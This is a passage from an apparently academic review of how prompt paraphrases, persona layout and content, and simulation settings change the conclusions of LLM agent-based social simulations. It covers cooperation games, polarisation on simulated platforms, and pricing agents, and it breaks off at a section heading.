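The epidemic study shows the effect of changing a few words in one simulation. *Bias Cascade* (Zheng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence on how often rewording changes an experiment's conclusion. Its benchmark, REFLEX, contains simulated versions of 30 classic experiments on people, from public-goods games to labour markets. Each compares a treatment with a control that differs in one social factor, such as whether agents can punish each other or how a network connects them. Most run for five to ten rounds with 4 to 16 agents. The agents' profiles come from 2,185 adults' survey answers about their personality, age and education, and the agents see neither the original paper's title nor the result it predicts.

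REFLEX scores each effect by whether its direction matches the one found in people. In the original study of punishment, people contributed more to a common fund when they could punish free riders. In one simulated group, contributions fell from 46 per cent of the available resources to zero without punishment and rose from 49 to 56 per cent with it, so the result counts as aligned. In another experiment, a comment that started with one upvote attracted more upvotes from people than a comment that started with none. All 12 agents in one simulated group upvoted the comment in both conditions, so the result is null. In a third experiment, people took up a new behaviour more readily in a clustered network than in a random one. The effect was reversed in one simulated population, where 29 per cent adopted the behaviour in the clustered network and 50 per cent in the random one.

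The net directional score is the share of aligned results minus the share of reversed ones:

$$\text{NDS} = \frac{\text{aligned} - \text{reversed}}{\text{all results}}$$

The score runs from −1 to 1, and a simulator that chose directions at random would average zero. The language model GLM-5.3 ran each experiment with five different samples of agents. It averaged 19.8 aligned, 4.0 null and 6.2 reversed results per 30 experiments, for a score of 0.453, the best of the eight models tested.

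A much higher score is possible on these tasks. The simulation scored 0.853 when fixed decision rules written by GLM-5.3 controlled the agents in place of the language model. GLM-5.3 scored 0.847 when asked to predict the direction of each effect directly, without a simulation.

Zheng, Yao and colleagues then changed one thing at a time. They rewrote the role instruction that all agents share in five ways and reported the best and worst of the five. In separate tests, they added background information to the prompts or enlarged the groups.

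| Change from the original set-up of GLM-5.3 | Score | Change in score (95 per cent interval) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.453 | – |
| Worst of five paraphrases | 0.220 | −0.233 (−0.440 to −0.047) |
| Best of five paraphrases | 0.593 | +0.140 (0.013 to 0.287) |
| Neutral background on the experiment | 0.433 | −0.020 (−0.180 to 0.147) |
| Historical material on classic studies | 0.413 | −0.040 (−0.180 to 0.113) |
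| The model's own prediction of the effect | 0.520 | +0.067 (−0.027 to 0.233) |
| 1.5 times as many agents | 0.427 | −0.027 (−0.173 to 0.133) |
| Twice as many agents | 0.520 | +0.067 (−0.120 to 0.267) |

Judged by its own interval, each paraphrase in the table differs significantly from the original. But these two are the extremes of five, and extremes can look significant by chance even when rewording has no effect. The intervals imply p-values of very roughly 0.02 and 0.045. With five paraphrases tested, Holm's correction would require the smaller p-value to be below 0.01, so neither difference would remain significant.

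The gap between the two paraphrases is better evidence. The other five changes, none of them significant, produced scores between 0.413 and 0.520, a range of 0.107, which gives an idea of how much five scores can vary with little or no real effect. The five paraphrases had a range of 0.373, more than three times as wide, so chance is an unlikely explanation. That range is also wider than the 0.313 gap between the best and worst of the eight models. With the least favourable wording, GLM-5.3 would have dropped from first place to sixth. Only GLM-5.3 was tested with different wordings, so we don't know how much the same paraphrases would change the other seven models' scores.

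The results do not rule out a meaningful effect of group size or background information. Three of the five intervals include an improvement of 0.14, as large as the one under the best paraphrase, so an equivalence test with a tight tolerance would fail. But all five intervals exclude a fall as large as the one under the worst paraphrase.

The net score can also stay the same when conclusions change, as when a paraphrase corrects the direction of one experiment's effect and reverses another that was right. The score doesn't measure the size of an effect. Any difference between treatment and control above one ten-billionth counts, so a rewording can shrink a large effect almost to nothing without lowering the score, as long as the direction holds.

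### When two wordings are the same

Zheng, Yao and colleagues call their rewrites approximate paraphrases, but they print none of them and do not say how they judged that the meaning stayed the same. If the worst paraphrase told agents to be "a rational participant" where the original said "a participant", the fall in the score would be due to a change in meaning rather than wording. Readers cannot rule this out, which weakens what is otherwise the most alarming result on wording.

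One way to check whether two wordings have the same meaning is to ask people, as linguists do for single words. In *ProLex* (2024), a dataset of word substitutes for language learners, annotators accept a word if it conveys exactly the same meaning in the given sentence. But their scheme also allows a figurative use with a similar meaning, such as "embarked on" for "pursued" in a sentence about university studies. People also disagree with each other. In a survey reported in *Lexical Substitution is not Synonym Substitution* (2025), no substitute won a clear majority, so the researchers suspected that such preferences are highly subjective.

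An agent's instructions run to a hundred words or more, and small differences can add up over that length. Researchers could ask a few people who don't know the hypothesis whether two prompts mean the same thing, and report the share who say yes alongside the result. This would cost far less than running the simulation.

A language model can also act as the judge. *Conceptizer* (2026) prompts two models to propose a wide range of synonyms and a third to filter them, which makes it practical to check thousands of pairs. However, the judge's errors may resemble those of the agents. If language models generally treat "learns" as more urgent than people do, a model acting as judge might reject it as a substitute where people would accept it. The test would then leave out the kind of pair it was meant to find. Using a judge from a different developer helps only if the two models learned different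 habits, so it is still worth having people check a sample of the pairs.

The remaining option is to call two wordings equivalent if they should lead to the same behaviour. If this means the agents' behaviour, the definition is circular. Any two wordings that changed the outcome would not count as paraphrases, so no simulation could ever be sensitive to wording. Language models are also poor at predicting the effect of a wording. *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (2025) found that they can write variations of a prompt but can't assess which will work best.

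The definition works if the prediction is about *people* and the researcher writes it down before the runs. Williams and Hosseinichimeh came close to this. Before running the simulation, they classed "learns" as different in meaning from "knows" and said which way the change should push behaviour. By their classification, the 10-point shift is a response to content and counts in favour of the simulation. The result for the savings line is more worrying, because the agents moved in the direction the researchers had ruled out.

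Whether a result counts as a defect can depend on who judges whether the prompts are equivalent. Most readers would probably say that Ju and colleagues request the same information in both of their decoding prompts. A survey designer would expect different answers, because people tend to answer yes to yes-or-no questions.

Some prompt changes go beyond paraphrase. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026), a study of contributions to a shared fund, compared its standard prompt with a minimal one and with one that omits the agent's "cooperation tendency", a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much weight the agent gives the group's interests. How much the prompt mattered depended on the language model. Omitting the number removes information that agents had been told to act on, so a resulting change in behavior doesn't show that the simulation is fragile.

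### The reply that people respond to wording too

Defenders of these simulations can answer that wording affects people too. More patients accept an operation when a doctor says that 90 per cent survive it than when the doctor says that 10 per cent die. If agents stand in for people, they should also be somewhat sensitive to wording.

This reply holds only if agents respond to the same changes as people do, in the same direction and by a similar amount. None of the three studies tested this by giving both wordings to people and to agents and comparing the shifts. That test would be easy to run on the epidemic simulation, where the prompt is a short story followed by a yes-or-no question that people could also answer. If people who read "learns" also stayed at home more often, by about 10 points, the reply would hold for that verb. The savings line would make a sharper test, because the agents'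 behaviour shifted in the opposite direction to the one the researchers expected in people.

The limited evidence in REFLEX counts against the reply, because the agents were not sensitive in the way people are. A comment's displayed score swayed people in the original experiment, but the agents mostly ignored it. About three-quarters of the results for that experiment were null across the eight models, and in the case that Zheng, Yao and colleagues describe in detail, every agent upvoted the comment whether it started at −1, 0 or +1. Yet paraphrasing the role instruction, which people never receive, was enough to move GLM-5.3 across most of the range that separates good simulators from bad ones.

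The role instruction has no counterpart in the original experiments. Nobody tells a human volunteer to be a participant, so the effect of the paraphrases can't reproduce a human response to wording. The same is true of the decoding prompt of Ju and colleagues, which no agent reads, and of the way a persona is presented. In the experiment by Ye and colleagues, changing only the persona's representation cut cooperation by 75 points. The reply can therefore apply only to text that describes the agent's situation, such as news of a virus or the rules of a game.

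Even there, a human-like response to wording would not make the result robust. If people and agents both become more careful on "learning" of a virus, an epidemic simulated with that verb describes a town that has only just heard the news, so the verb would be wrong for a modeller studying the second month of an outbreak.

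## Changing how a persona is described

A researcher can change a persona's layout, wording, level of detail, or content (the traits, loyalties and goals it gives the agent). Changes to layout and wording are representation changes, while changes to content are design changes. Detail is harder to classify, because adding almost any fact about a person also adds content. Most persona experiments, including the one with the largest effect, change several of these at once.

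### One strategist in three layouts

Ye and colleagues set out to change only the persona's layout. Both agents in their ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma received the same strategic persona, written as prose, a bullet list or a two-column table. Each of four models played 30 games with each layout.

| Model | Prose to bullets | Prose to table | Bullets to table |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | −75.2 | −1.2 (n.s.) | +74.0 |
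| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −77.7 | −14.3 | +63.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −35.7 | −36.0 | −0.3 (n.s.) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −1.3 | −7.7 | −6.3 (n.s.) |

The figures are percentage-point changes in the cooperation rate, and "n.s." marks changes that were not significant. GPT-5.2 cooperated in 98.2 per cent of moves with prose, 23.0 per cent with bullets and 97.0 per cent with the table. Changing the game's description or the format of its history had smaller effects on every model except DeepSeek.

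The prose and bulleted personas differ in a little more than format, although Ye and colleagues describe them in their earlier position paper as differing "only in surface format".

| Part | Prose | Bullets | Table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | "You are a strategic participant" | "Persona profile:" | column heads "Persona" and "Value" |
| Aim | "focused on maximizing your long-term payoff" | "Maximize your long-term payoff" | as in bullets, with the label "Goal" |
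| Opponent | "Study opponent behavior for exploitable patterns" | "Study opponent for exploitable patterns" | as in bullets, with the label "Observation focus" |
| Method | "adjust your strategy to gain advantage" | "Adjust strategy to gain advantage" | as in bullets, with the label "Strategy" |
| Attitude | "while staying competitive" | "Stay strategic and competitive" | as in bullets, with the label "Style" |

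GPT-5.2 cooperated 74 points more with the table than with the bullet list. Both use the same clipped phrases, so clipping alone can't explain the difference, which leaves the layout and the labels. The table's labels make long-term payoff the goal and competitiveness a matter of style. The prose version ranks them similarly, putting competitiveness last, in a subordinate phrase. In the bullet list, competitiveness is one of four equal commands. A person who read only the list could reasonably conclude that beating the other player matters as much as scoring well, and two players who both think so will defect.

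For Gemini 2.5 Flash, however, cooperation fell by about 36 points with either the bullets or the table, so the clipped wording they share is the likelier cause.

Each layout also has only one text. Thirty games show how much the outcome varies for that text, but not how much it would vary between different bullet lists.

Unreadable answers, which the program records as defections, might have lowered cooperation too. The paper gives no failure rates, but its payoff figures make this an unlikely main cause. If $c$ is the cooperation rate and $m$ is the share of rounds in which exactly one agent cooperates, the game's payoffs of 3, 1, 5 and 0 points give each agent this average per round:

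$$\text{payoff} = 1 + 2c + \frac{m}{2}$$

When the persona was written in bullets instead of prose, GPT-5.2's average payoff fell by 1.478 points and its cooperation rate, $c$, fell by 0.752. These figures imply that $m$, the share of rounds in which only one agent cooperated, rose by only 0.05, or 15 rounds in 300. Almost all of the fall in payoff therefore came from mutual cooperation giving way to mutual defection. If both agents had always tried to cooperate and independent parsing failures had cut cooperation to 23 per cent, one agent would have cooperated alone in about 35 per cent of rounds. The actual share with bullets was at most 9 per cent.

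A rare unreadable answer could still lead the agents to retaliate against each other, because the other agent sees it in the history as a real defection. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) also records unreadable answers as defections, but caps them at 2 per cent of decisions. Even at 2 per cent, about a third of ten-round games would contain at least one false defection.

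A small experiment could separate these explanations by first comparing four versions of the persona: the original sentences as a paragraph, the same sentences as bullets, the clipped phrases as a paragraph, and the clipped phrases as bullets. If cooperation collapses in both bulleted versions, the layout is responsible. If it collapses in both clipped versions, the wording is responsible. If it collapses only with clipped bullets, the collapse requires both. Two more versions, a bullet list with the table's labels and a table without them, would show the effect of the labels. The researchers would also count unreadable answers for each version and check whether the result holds in games that have none. With 30 games per version, the six versions would take 3,600 model calls, about a quarter of the number Ye and colleagues' social network needs for 30 runs of a single wording. Several writers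 could then produce their own lists and paragraphs to test whether the effect occurs with bullet lists in general or only with this one.

### Traits and roles that backfire

Researchers who change a persona's content usually expect the outcome to move in a particular direction. Han and colleagues tested this with a one-line persona, either "You are cooperative." or "You are selfish." Five models each played against themselves in 10,000 ten-round games across five languages. The agents had to minimise penalties rather than collect points, and the researchers varied the size of the penalties.

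In games where at least one penalty was above 1, the cooperative persona raised cooperation by 20.7 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 22.4 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. It had no clear effect on GPT-5.4 Nano. Grok 4.20 cooperated 30.3 points less with the cooperative persona than with the selfish one, and Qwen3 235B cooperated 67.9 points less. In games where no penalty was above 1, all five models cooperated more with the selfish persona.

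Han and colleagues do not claim to know why. Some agents may have mistaken the penalties for points. The action that counts as cooperation brings a penalty of 10 or 2, depending on the other player, while defection brings 6 or 0. A selfish agent that made this mistake would therefore always "cooperate". A cooperative agent that made it would prefer mutual defection, where both players get 6, to mutual cooperation, where both get 2. The mistake is easy to make with the Chinese and Arabic prompts, which list penalties but ask the agent to maximise a reward. But those two prompts can't explain the whole effect. If Qwen3 had reacted in reverse only in those two languages, and normally or not at all in the other three, the average gap could not have exceeded 40 points.

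A persona can also describe a role in society. In *When Identity Overrides Incentives*, Manoranjan and Gaikwad (2026) had four agents play an industrialist, a government, an environmental activist and a citizen. Each chose once between two actions, such as polluting or producing cleanly, without seeing the others' choices. The researchers checked whether each combination of choices was a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player could gain by changing only its own action.

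In 12 of the 53 scenarios, the payoffs favoured an equilibrium in which industry pollutes and nobody acts against it. Agents with role personas almost never reached it, even when their prompts contained the full table of payoffs. When the researchers removed the personas but kept the payoffs in the prompts, Qwen2.5-32B reached it in 90 per cent of 60 runs and Qwen2.5-7B in 65 per cent, while Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B never did. All four are small models from 2024 or earlier, and larger current ones may behave differently.

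The other 41 scenarios make it doubtful that the personas had been stopping the Qwen agents from following their incentives. In those scenarios the payoffs favoured clean production, regulation and green consumption. Without personas, Qwen2.5-32B reached that equilibrium in 96.1 per cent of runs when the payoffs were hidden, but in only 16.6 per cent when they were visible. An agent that followed its payoffs should have reached it more often when it could see them. The agents without personas were also told to act strategically, and that instruction may itself have pushed them towards selfish choices.

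Manoranjan and Gaikwad also tried seven versions of the personas in each scenario, which produced an average of 2.2 to 2.4 different outcomes per scenario. Some versions changed how strongly the prompt stressed the role or the payoffs, so this did not test wording alone. Seven runs of a single version might also have produced more than one outcome. Their significance test compares models with each other and doesn't separate the effect of a new persona from run-to-run variation.

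### Removing layers of political identity

In *The Challenge of Realistic Personas in Generative Agent-Based Modeling*, Michailidis and Santos (2026) of the University of Amsterdam studied persona content in a society where agents do react to each other. They placed 500 GPT-4o-mini agents on a Twitter-like platform. Each persona came from one person's answers to the American National Election Studies, a large survey of US voters. A program turned the answers into statements such as "You are a strong Democrat." If the respondent had rated a group or politician very high or very low on a scale from 0 to 100, the persona included a statement that the agent loved or hated them.

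At each step, an agent reads ten posts, five from accounts it follows and five selected by an algorithm that favors the opposing party. It can repost one, share a news headline or do nothing. After reposting, it sees the author's short biography and decides whether to follow the author. Each run lasted 5,000 steps, and each condition had ten runs.

The researchers removed three layers of the persona cumulatively: first the lists of loves and hates, then the party statement, then the statement about the agent's vote in 2020. The agents kept their demographic details, the issues they cared about and an ideology such as "slightly liberal". The main outcome was the E-I index:

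$$EI = \frac{E - I}{E + I}$$

$E$ is the number of links between Democrats and Republicans, and $I$ is the number of links within a party. The index is −1 when no links cross party lines and 0 when half of the links do.

With full personas, almost no links crossed party lines, even though the algorithm kept showing agents posts from the other side. Cross-party links increased significantly when the researchers removed the loves and hates and the party statement, and increased further when they also removed the vote. Partisan agents also gained less of an advantage in reposts. Removing the same statements from only the public biographies had small, non-significant effects. An agent's own instructions apparently mattered more than what others could read about it, although a biography without these statements may still have revealed which side the agent was on.

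In *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026) extended the experiment to four models, with a smaller simulation for the most expensive one, GPT-5.4-mini. As they removed partisan statements, the network moved from near-complete segregation towards the levels of cross-party contact in real Twitter networks. One of their benchmarks is a network of US legislators in which 21.5 per cent of links cross party lines (an E-I index of −0.57). Legislators are more partisan than most users, so the share of cross-party links among ordinary people might well be higher.

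Less partisan personas may be bound to produce a less partisan network, but every version describes the same survey respondents, and the researchers removed only statements that came from the respondents' own answers. The survey doesn't determine which answers belong in a persona. It records which party someone prefers, but not how often they think about politics while scrolling through posts. A persona puts that preference into every prompt, which Michailidis and colleagues suggest makes politics far more salient to the agents than to the people they represent.

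Michailidis and colleagues added non-political preferences to the personas to test whether the problem was only that politics took up too large a share of each description. Polarisation did not fall. In this simulation, a few partisan sentences affected polarisation more than the total amount of detail did.

The shortened personas may have produced a more realistic level of cross-party contact for the wrong reason. Real voters have parties, and leaving the party out might offset another error, such as a model's tendency to exaggerate partisanship. No version matched all the real-world benchmarks, and Michailidis and colleagues warn against validating a simulation on a single outcome. The experiment also always removed the loves and hates first, so it can't show how the party statement affects the results when they are still included. Testing all eight combinations of the three layers would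 show this.

### Detail that a model invents

Survey data rarely cover everything researchers want in a persona, so many of them ask a language model to fill in the rest. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, generated about a million personas with six open models to see how this affects simulated opinion. They compared personas with four levels of invented detail. The simplest contained only census data such as age, sex, race and state. At the second level, a model added facts such as income and occupation from fixed categories. At the third, it added subjective attributes such as political views and leisure interests, and at the fourth it wrote a free-form description of the person.

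The researchers then had the personas vote in simulated US presidential elections. When Llama 3.1 70B both wrote the personas and voted as them, the census personas came closest to the real 2024 result. The vote moved left as the model invented more detail, until the Democrats won every state. Simulations of the 2016 and 2020 elections showed the same drift, although those results were probably in the model's training data. The drift also appeared when one model wrote the personas and another voted as them. Outside politics, personas with more invented detail were more likely to choose an environmentally friendly car over a cheaper one, and *La La Land* over *Transformers*.

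The invented biographies were also unusually cheerful. Words such as "love", "proud" and "community" were common, while hardship was largely absent. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of more detail from the effect of cheerful content. A better test would compare the invented biographies with equally long ones based on interviews with real people, or with ones that a model was told to write with a realistic amount of hardship. The bias also doesn't always run in the same direction. Li and colleagues found one model, Yi-34B, that leaned strongly to the right.

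These were polls of separate personas that did not try to persuade each other. In a society, however, the personas determine where opinions start. In the DeGroot model, each new opinion is an average of earlier ones, so a population that starts entirely on one side of an issue can never cross to the other. The biographies a researcher invents for such a society may therefore determine much of the result before the first round.

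### Populations that are too alike

Even if the average persona is accurate, the personas may vary too little. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) describes agents tending to behave like an "average persona", giving typical responses with much less variation than real people show. Low variation can change how a group behaves. In the Hegselmann–Krause model with a tolerance of 0.5, agents that all hear each other and start within 0.5 of one another agree after one step. If the same number of agents start spread across the full scale from −1 to 1, they can settle into separate camps.

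Stereotyping can reduce variation within groups while exaggerating the differences between them. Michailidis and colleagues cite a study by Bisbee and colleagues in which synthetic survey respondents matched people fairly well on average but were more partisan within subgroups. They also cite Chang and colleagues, who asked models to generate whole social networks from census-based personas. The models overestimated how strongly people connect with others who share their politics, and political party predicted connections better than gender, age, race or religion. An accurate overall average is therefore weak evidence that a simulation has the right amount of division.

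Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?*, varied the diversity of a society directly. The study ran 991 simulations of 100 agents each, across six political topics and six models. Each agent had scores from 0 to 1 on the "Big Five" personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Bin Tareaf changed the average and the spread of a trait separately. Because scores can't exceed 1, a society with an average of 0.8 loses part of its upper tail and ends up less varied than one with an average of 0.5, so Bin Tareaf also calculated the actual spread in each run.

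Of all the changes to personality, changing the spread of personalities across agents had the largest effects. Diverse societies held a wider range of opinions than uniform ones, but they were less segregated, with more contact between camps. Uniform personas therefore reduce polarisation if it means a wide range of opinions, but increase it if it means a lack of contact between camps. Some of the segregation may come from the platform, whose feed favours posts by agents with similar opinions.

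The effect of one trait could also depend on another. More openness increased polarisation in disagreeable societies but reduced it in agreeable ones, and the same pattern appeared in a second model family. Two studies of openness could therefore reach opposite conclusions, even with the same model and network, if one used only agreeable personas and the other only disagreeable ones.

These experiments assume that agents have the personalities in their prompts. Bin Tareaf checked this with a questionnaire, but questionnaire scores are unstable. In *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues gave personality tests to 25 open models and found that changing the order of the questions could shift the scores considerably. Rewording the questions made answers more variable in the largest models they tested this way. Detailed personas did not reliably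 make answers steadier. Answers varied less when the persona was a Buddhist monk and more when it was a person with schizophrenia.

Tosato and colleagues tested models one at a time, so the effect on a society is unknown. But if some personas make agents more erratic than others, each new persona may need its own pilot runs.

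## Changing how the environment is described and set up

Besides a persona, an agent's prompt describes its situation through the names of its moves, the record of earlier rounds and the posts it sees. The simulation program also has settings the agent never sees, such as how often it gets a turn. Rewording the description is a representation change, while changing one of the program's settings is a design change.

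### One game in three vocabularies

Ye and colleagues kept the prose version of their strategic persona and described the Prisoner's Dilemma in three ways, always with the same payoffs. The standard description names the game and calls the moves "Cooperate" and "Defect". In the moral description, a player either cooperates fairly or exploits "the other person for personal gain". The third presents cooperation as safer but vulnerable, and defection as riskier but potentially more rewarding.

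| Change of description | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard to moral | +19.3 | +0.8 (n.s.) | −9.0 (n.s.) | +2.2 |
| Standard to risk | +4.7 (n.s.) | +3.3 | −7.5 (n.s.) | −6.7 |
| Moral to risk | −14.7 | +2.5 (n.s.) | +1.5 (n.s.) | −8.8 |

The figures are percentage-point changes in cooperation between two agents, and "n.s." again marks changes that were not significant.

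The word "exploit" implies a moral judgement, so GPT-5.2 may have cooperated more because it considered whether it was wronging somebody as well as how many points it scored. The moral text also refers to the opponent as a person and drops the game's name, which gives the model less to connect with the many texts about the Prisoner's Dilemma in its training data. Any of these changes could have produced the 19-point difference. The persona complicates the comparison because it includes an instruction to look for "exploitable patterns", which a move called "exploit" fits well.

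The risk description goes further and includes a doubtful claim about the game, that cooperation is safer. Cooperating yields 3 or 0 and defecting yields 5 or 1, so defection has the better worst case in any single round. Cooperation is safer only in that it is less likely to provoke retaliation.

Even two neutral descriptions of a game may produce different cooperation rates. In the framing experiment, the moral label raised GPT-5.2's cooperation by 19.3 points, so the model cooperated in at most 80.7 per cent of moves under the standard description. In the persona experiment, it cooperated in 98.2 per cent, with the same persona and a game description that also used standard terms. That prompt told each agent that its opponent was a model with the same prompt framing, and asked for a "reasonable" action. The standard text in the framing experiment did neither, and told the agent to maximise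 its total points. If these differences explain the gap of at least 17.5 points, they changed cooperation almost as much as the moral label did.

The format of the history had smaller effects. Ye and colleagues presented earlier rounds as a table or as sentences, each with or without summary statistics such as cooperation rates and running totals. An agent could work out these statistics from the history, but including them helps a model that counts badly. Without statistics, GPT-5.2 cooperated 6.2 points more with the table than with sentences, and the two formats with statistics fell in between. The largest gaps between formats for Claude and DeepSeek were 2.7 and 1.0 points, and neither was significant. Gemini's gap of 13.8 points was not significant either, which implies that the differences between its paired runs had a standard deviation of at least 27 points or so. With that much variation,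 an effect the size of GPT-5.2's could easily have gone unnoticed on Gemini.

### Pricing instructions that differ by a few phrases

In a simulated market, sellers can cooperate by keeping prices high at their customers' expense. Regulators worry that automated pricing could sustain high prices even when firms never communicate (*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, 2026). Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer tested whether the wording of an agent's instructions affects how high those prices go (*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, 2024, last revised August 2026).

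Two agents each set the price of one firm's product for 300 periods. An agent's prompt contains its unit cost, a maximum price, the last 100 periods of its own sales and profits along with both firms' prices, and the plans and insights it wrote down in the previous period. The agents can't communicate except through prices. Leaving out a factor that only changes the currency unit, firm 1 sells this many units at prices $p_1$ and $p_2$:

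$$q_1 = 100\,\frac{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25}}{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25}+e^{(2-p_2)/0.25}+1}$$

Each unit costs 1 to make. In the competitive benchmark, both firms charge about 1.47 and each earns about 22.3 per period, and neither can gain by changing its price alone. A monopolist that owned both firms would charge 1.92 and earn about 33.8 from each. But if two separate firms charged 1.92 and one then cut its price to 1.60, it would earn about 40.5 and the other about 17.3. Each firm is therefore tempted to undercut the other, much as in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

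Both versions of the instructions told the agent to make long-run profit its top priority and to explore many pricing strategies. One version then repeated the profit goal and warned against actions that "undermine profitability". The other allowed "risky or aggressive options", stated that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold", and advised the agent to settle on a strategy only once it was confident.

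Fish and colleagues ran each version 21 times on GPT-4-0613 between December 2023 and January 2024. Over the last 50 periods, agents whose prompt included the undercutting remark charged 1.69 on average, about halfway between the competitive and monopoly prices. Agents whose prompt repeated the profit goal charged substantially more, sometimes above the monopoly price, and their total profits came close to the monopoly level. The price difference is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.00001), and it reappeared when they added random shocks to demand.

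An employee given the two sets of instructions would probably price differently too, although Fish and colleagues call the phrases "seemingly innocuous". The undercutting remark gave the agents no new information. When the researchers asked fresh agents whether a lower price than the competitor's usually sells more, they said yes all 20 times under each version. But the remark did draw attention to undercutting, and the permission to be aggressive changed the content of the instructions. Because the versions differ in several phrases, the experiment can't show which phrase lowered prices.

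The study does show one way a phrase can affect prices 200 periods later. Agents carry their plans forward, and those with the repeated profit goal wrote more about keeping prices steady and less about undercutting. To test whether the plans influence prices, the researchers reset finished runs to an early period, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and erased its insights. The next price rose by 0.039 on average. Sentences about undercutting lowered it by 0.038. The researchers erased the insights in both cases, so that step can't explain why prices moved in opposite directions.

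With the repeated profit goal, agents matched about 10 per cent of a rival's last price change, compared with about 2 per cent under the undercutting remark. Fish and colleagues interpret this as a scheme of rewards and punishments, but even the larger response is weak. If one firm permanently cut its price to 1.60, a rival at 1.92 responding at that rate would eventually come down only to about 1.86, and the firm that made the cut would still earn about 38 per period. Judging by these figures, fear of a price war did more to keep prices high than actual punishment did.

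When the two agents had different versions of the instructions, the one with the undercutting remark charged less and earned more. Its rival charged less than it would have against an agent with the same version, so the effect of one firm's wording depended on the other's.

Another version told agents that profit is better sooner than later. Economic theory predicts lower prices from such agents, because they give less weight to profit lost in a future price war. In 12 runs the average price was 1.685, against 1.689 without the change, and the agents' plans mentioned price wars 1.7 times as often. Fish and colleagues speculate that mentioning the future, even to play it down, made the agents think about it more. The savings line in the epidemic simulation also failed to move behaviour in the expected direction.

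The researchers also ran auctions in which two agents bid for an item that both value equally, with the higher bidder paying its own bid. The prompt included one of two true statements, either that lower bids mean higher profits when the agent wins or that higher bids win more often. In 12 runs with each statement, agents given the first earned an average of 11.5 per cent of the item's value per auction, and agents given the second earned 0.6 per cent. That left the seller with about 77 per cent of the value in the first case and 99 per cent in the second.

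GPT-4-0613 is now more than three years old. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues reran the market on GPT-5.2 with the repeated profit goal, and the average price was 1.79, still well above the competitive level. They did not rerun the version with the undercutting remark, and nobody has shown that the gap between the two wordings persists in a newer model.

### How often agents act and how much they see

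The simulated social network of Ye and colleagues has several settings that the agents are not told about. Agents have eight neighbours on average, although a few have many more. The researchers separately raised an agent's chance of being active in a round, the length of its memory window and the number of posts it can see, and measured the effect on stance assortativity, the tendency of agents to interact with their own side. If 40 per cent of interactions would be between agents on the same side by chance, an increase of 0.1 in assortativity means that six more interactions in every hundred are between such agents.

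| Model | Activation probability, 0.3 to 0.5 | Memory window, 2 to 4 rounds | Maximum feed, 5 to 10 posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | +0.068 | −0.009 (n.s.) | +0.001 (n.s.) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.103 | +0.063 | +0.010 (n.s.) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.108 | +0.080 | +0.015 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | +0.107 | +0.092 | +0.008 (n.s.) |

Feed size made very little difference. For all four models, the 95 per cent interval lies between −0.05 and 0.05, so feed size passes an equivalence test with the same tolerance as the one used earlier for persona layout. GPT-5.2's result for memory also passes.

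The three settings probably depend on each other. The published prompt has no separate place for memories, so the memory window presumably decides how many rounds back the feed reaches. An agent with eight neighbours, each active with a probability of 0.3, would then have at most 4.8 posts available on average over two rounds, just under the feed limit of five. Raising the limit would add little for a typical agent, whereas more activity or a longer window would offer more posts to choose from, including more from its own side. With an activation probability of 0.5 and a window of four rounds, the same agent could have 16 posts available, and feed size might start to matter. This explanation doesn't account for GPT-5.2, which did not respond to the longer window.

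Ye and colleagues treat all three settings as implementation details with no bearing on the theory of echo chambers. That is debatable for activity, because researchers can measure how often real users post. Users averaged 24.3 messages per month in the social media data that Bück-Kaeffer, Sarangi and colleagues (2026) used for their agents in *The Silicon Society Cookbook*. An arbitrary activation probability is therefore a guess about a measurable quantity, and in Ye and colleagues' simulation the guess affects how segregated the society looks. They do count two other settings as relevant to the theory, and both affected the outcome: how far the initial network already links like-minded agents, and which stance group holds the best-connected positions.

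A limit can also hide an effect completely. In *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations*, Sarangi, Puelma Touzel and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents do more on a social network when an algorithm picks the posts they see than when the newest posts come first. They used their own software, SiliSocS, which lets researchers change one component at a time. The agents ran on Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, with ten runs per condition. Each active agent could first take at most 12 actions per step. Active agents averaged 11.2 actions with the newest posts first and 11.4 with either of two algorithms, which on its own suggests that the algorithm has no effect. When the researchers raised the limit to 20, the averages rose to 15.6 with the newest posts first and 16.9 with one of the algorithms, a small but significant difference.

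However, agents that see ten posts and take 16 actions don't behave much like people. The researchers therefore added instructions to act realistically, the strictest of which told agents that humans take very few actions. This cut activity to between 10 and 11 actions, and also asking the model to reason first cut it to about two. In both cases, activity no longer differed significantly between the feeds. With the larger Qwen3.5-9B, the difference remained under the strictest instruction. Agents took 13.0 actions with the newest posts first and 16.2 with the algorithm. A study of this network could therefore find a clear effect of algorithmic feeds or none, depending on an action limit, a sentence about realism and the size of the model.

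Measuring only one outcome can also hide an effect. In another experiment by Sarangi and colleagues, richer personas barely changed how varied the agents' vocabulary was, but widened the range of opinions in their posts. How much the agents' vocabularies differed from one another depended on whether the instruction for choosing an action encouraged careful reasoning, impulsive reactions or audience-seeking. The spread across these three versions was larger than the difference between GPT-4o-mini and the stronger GPT-4o.

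### Seven choices varied together

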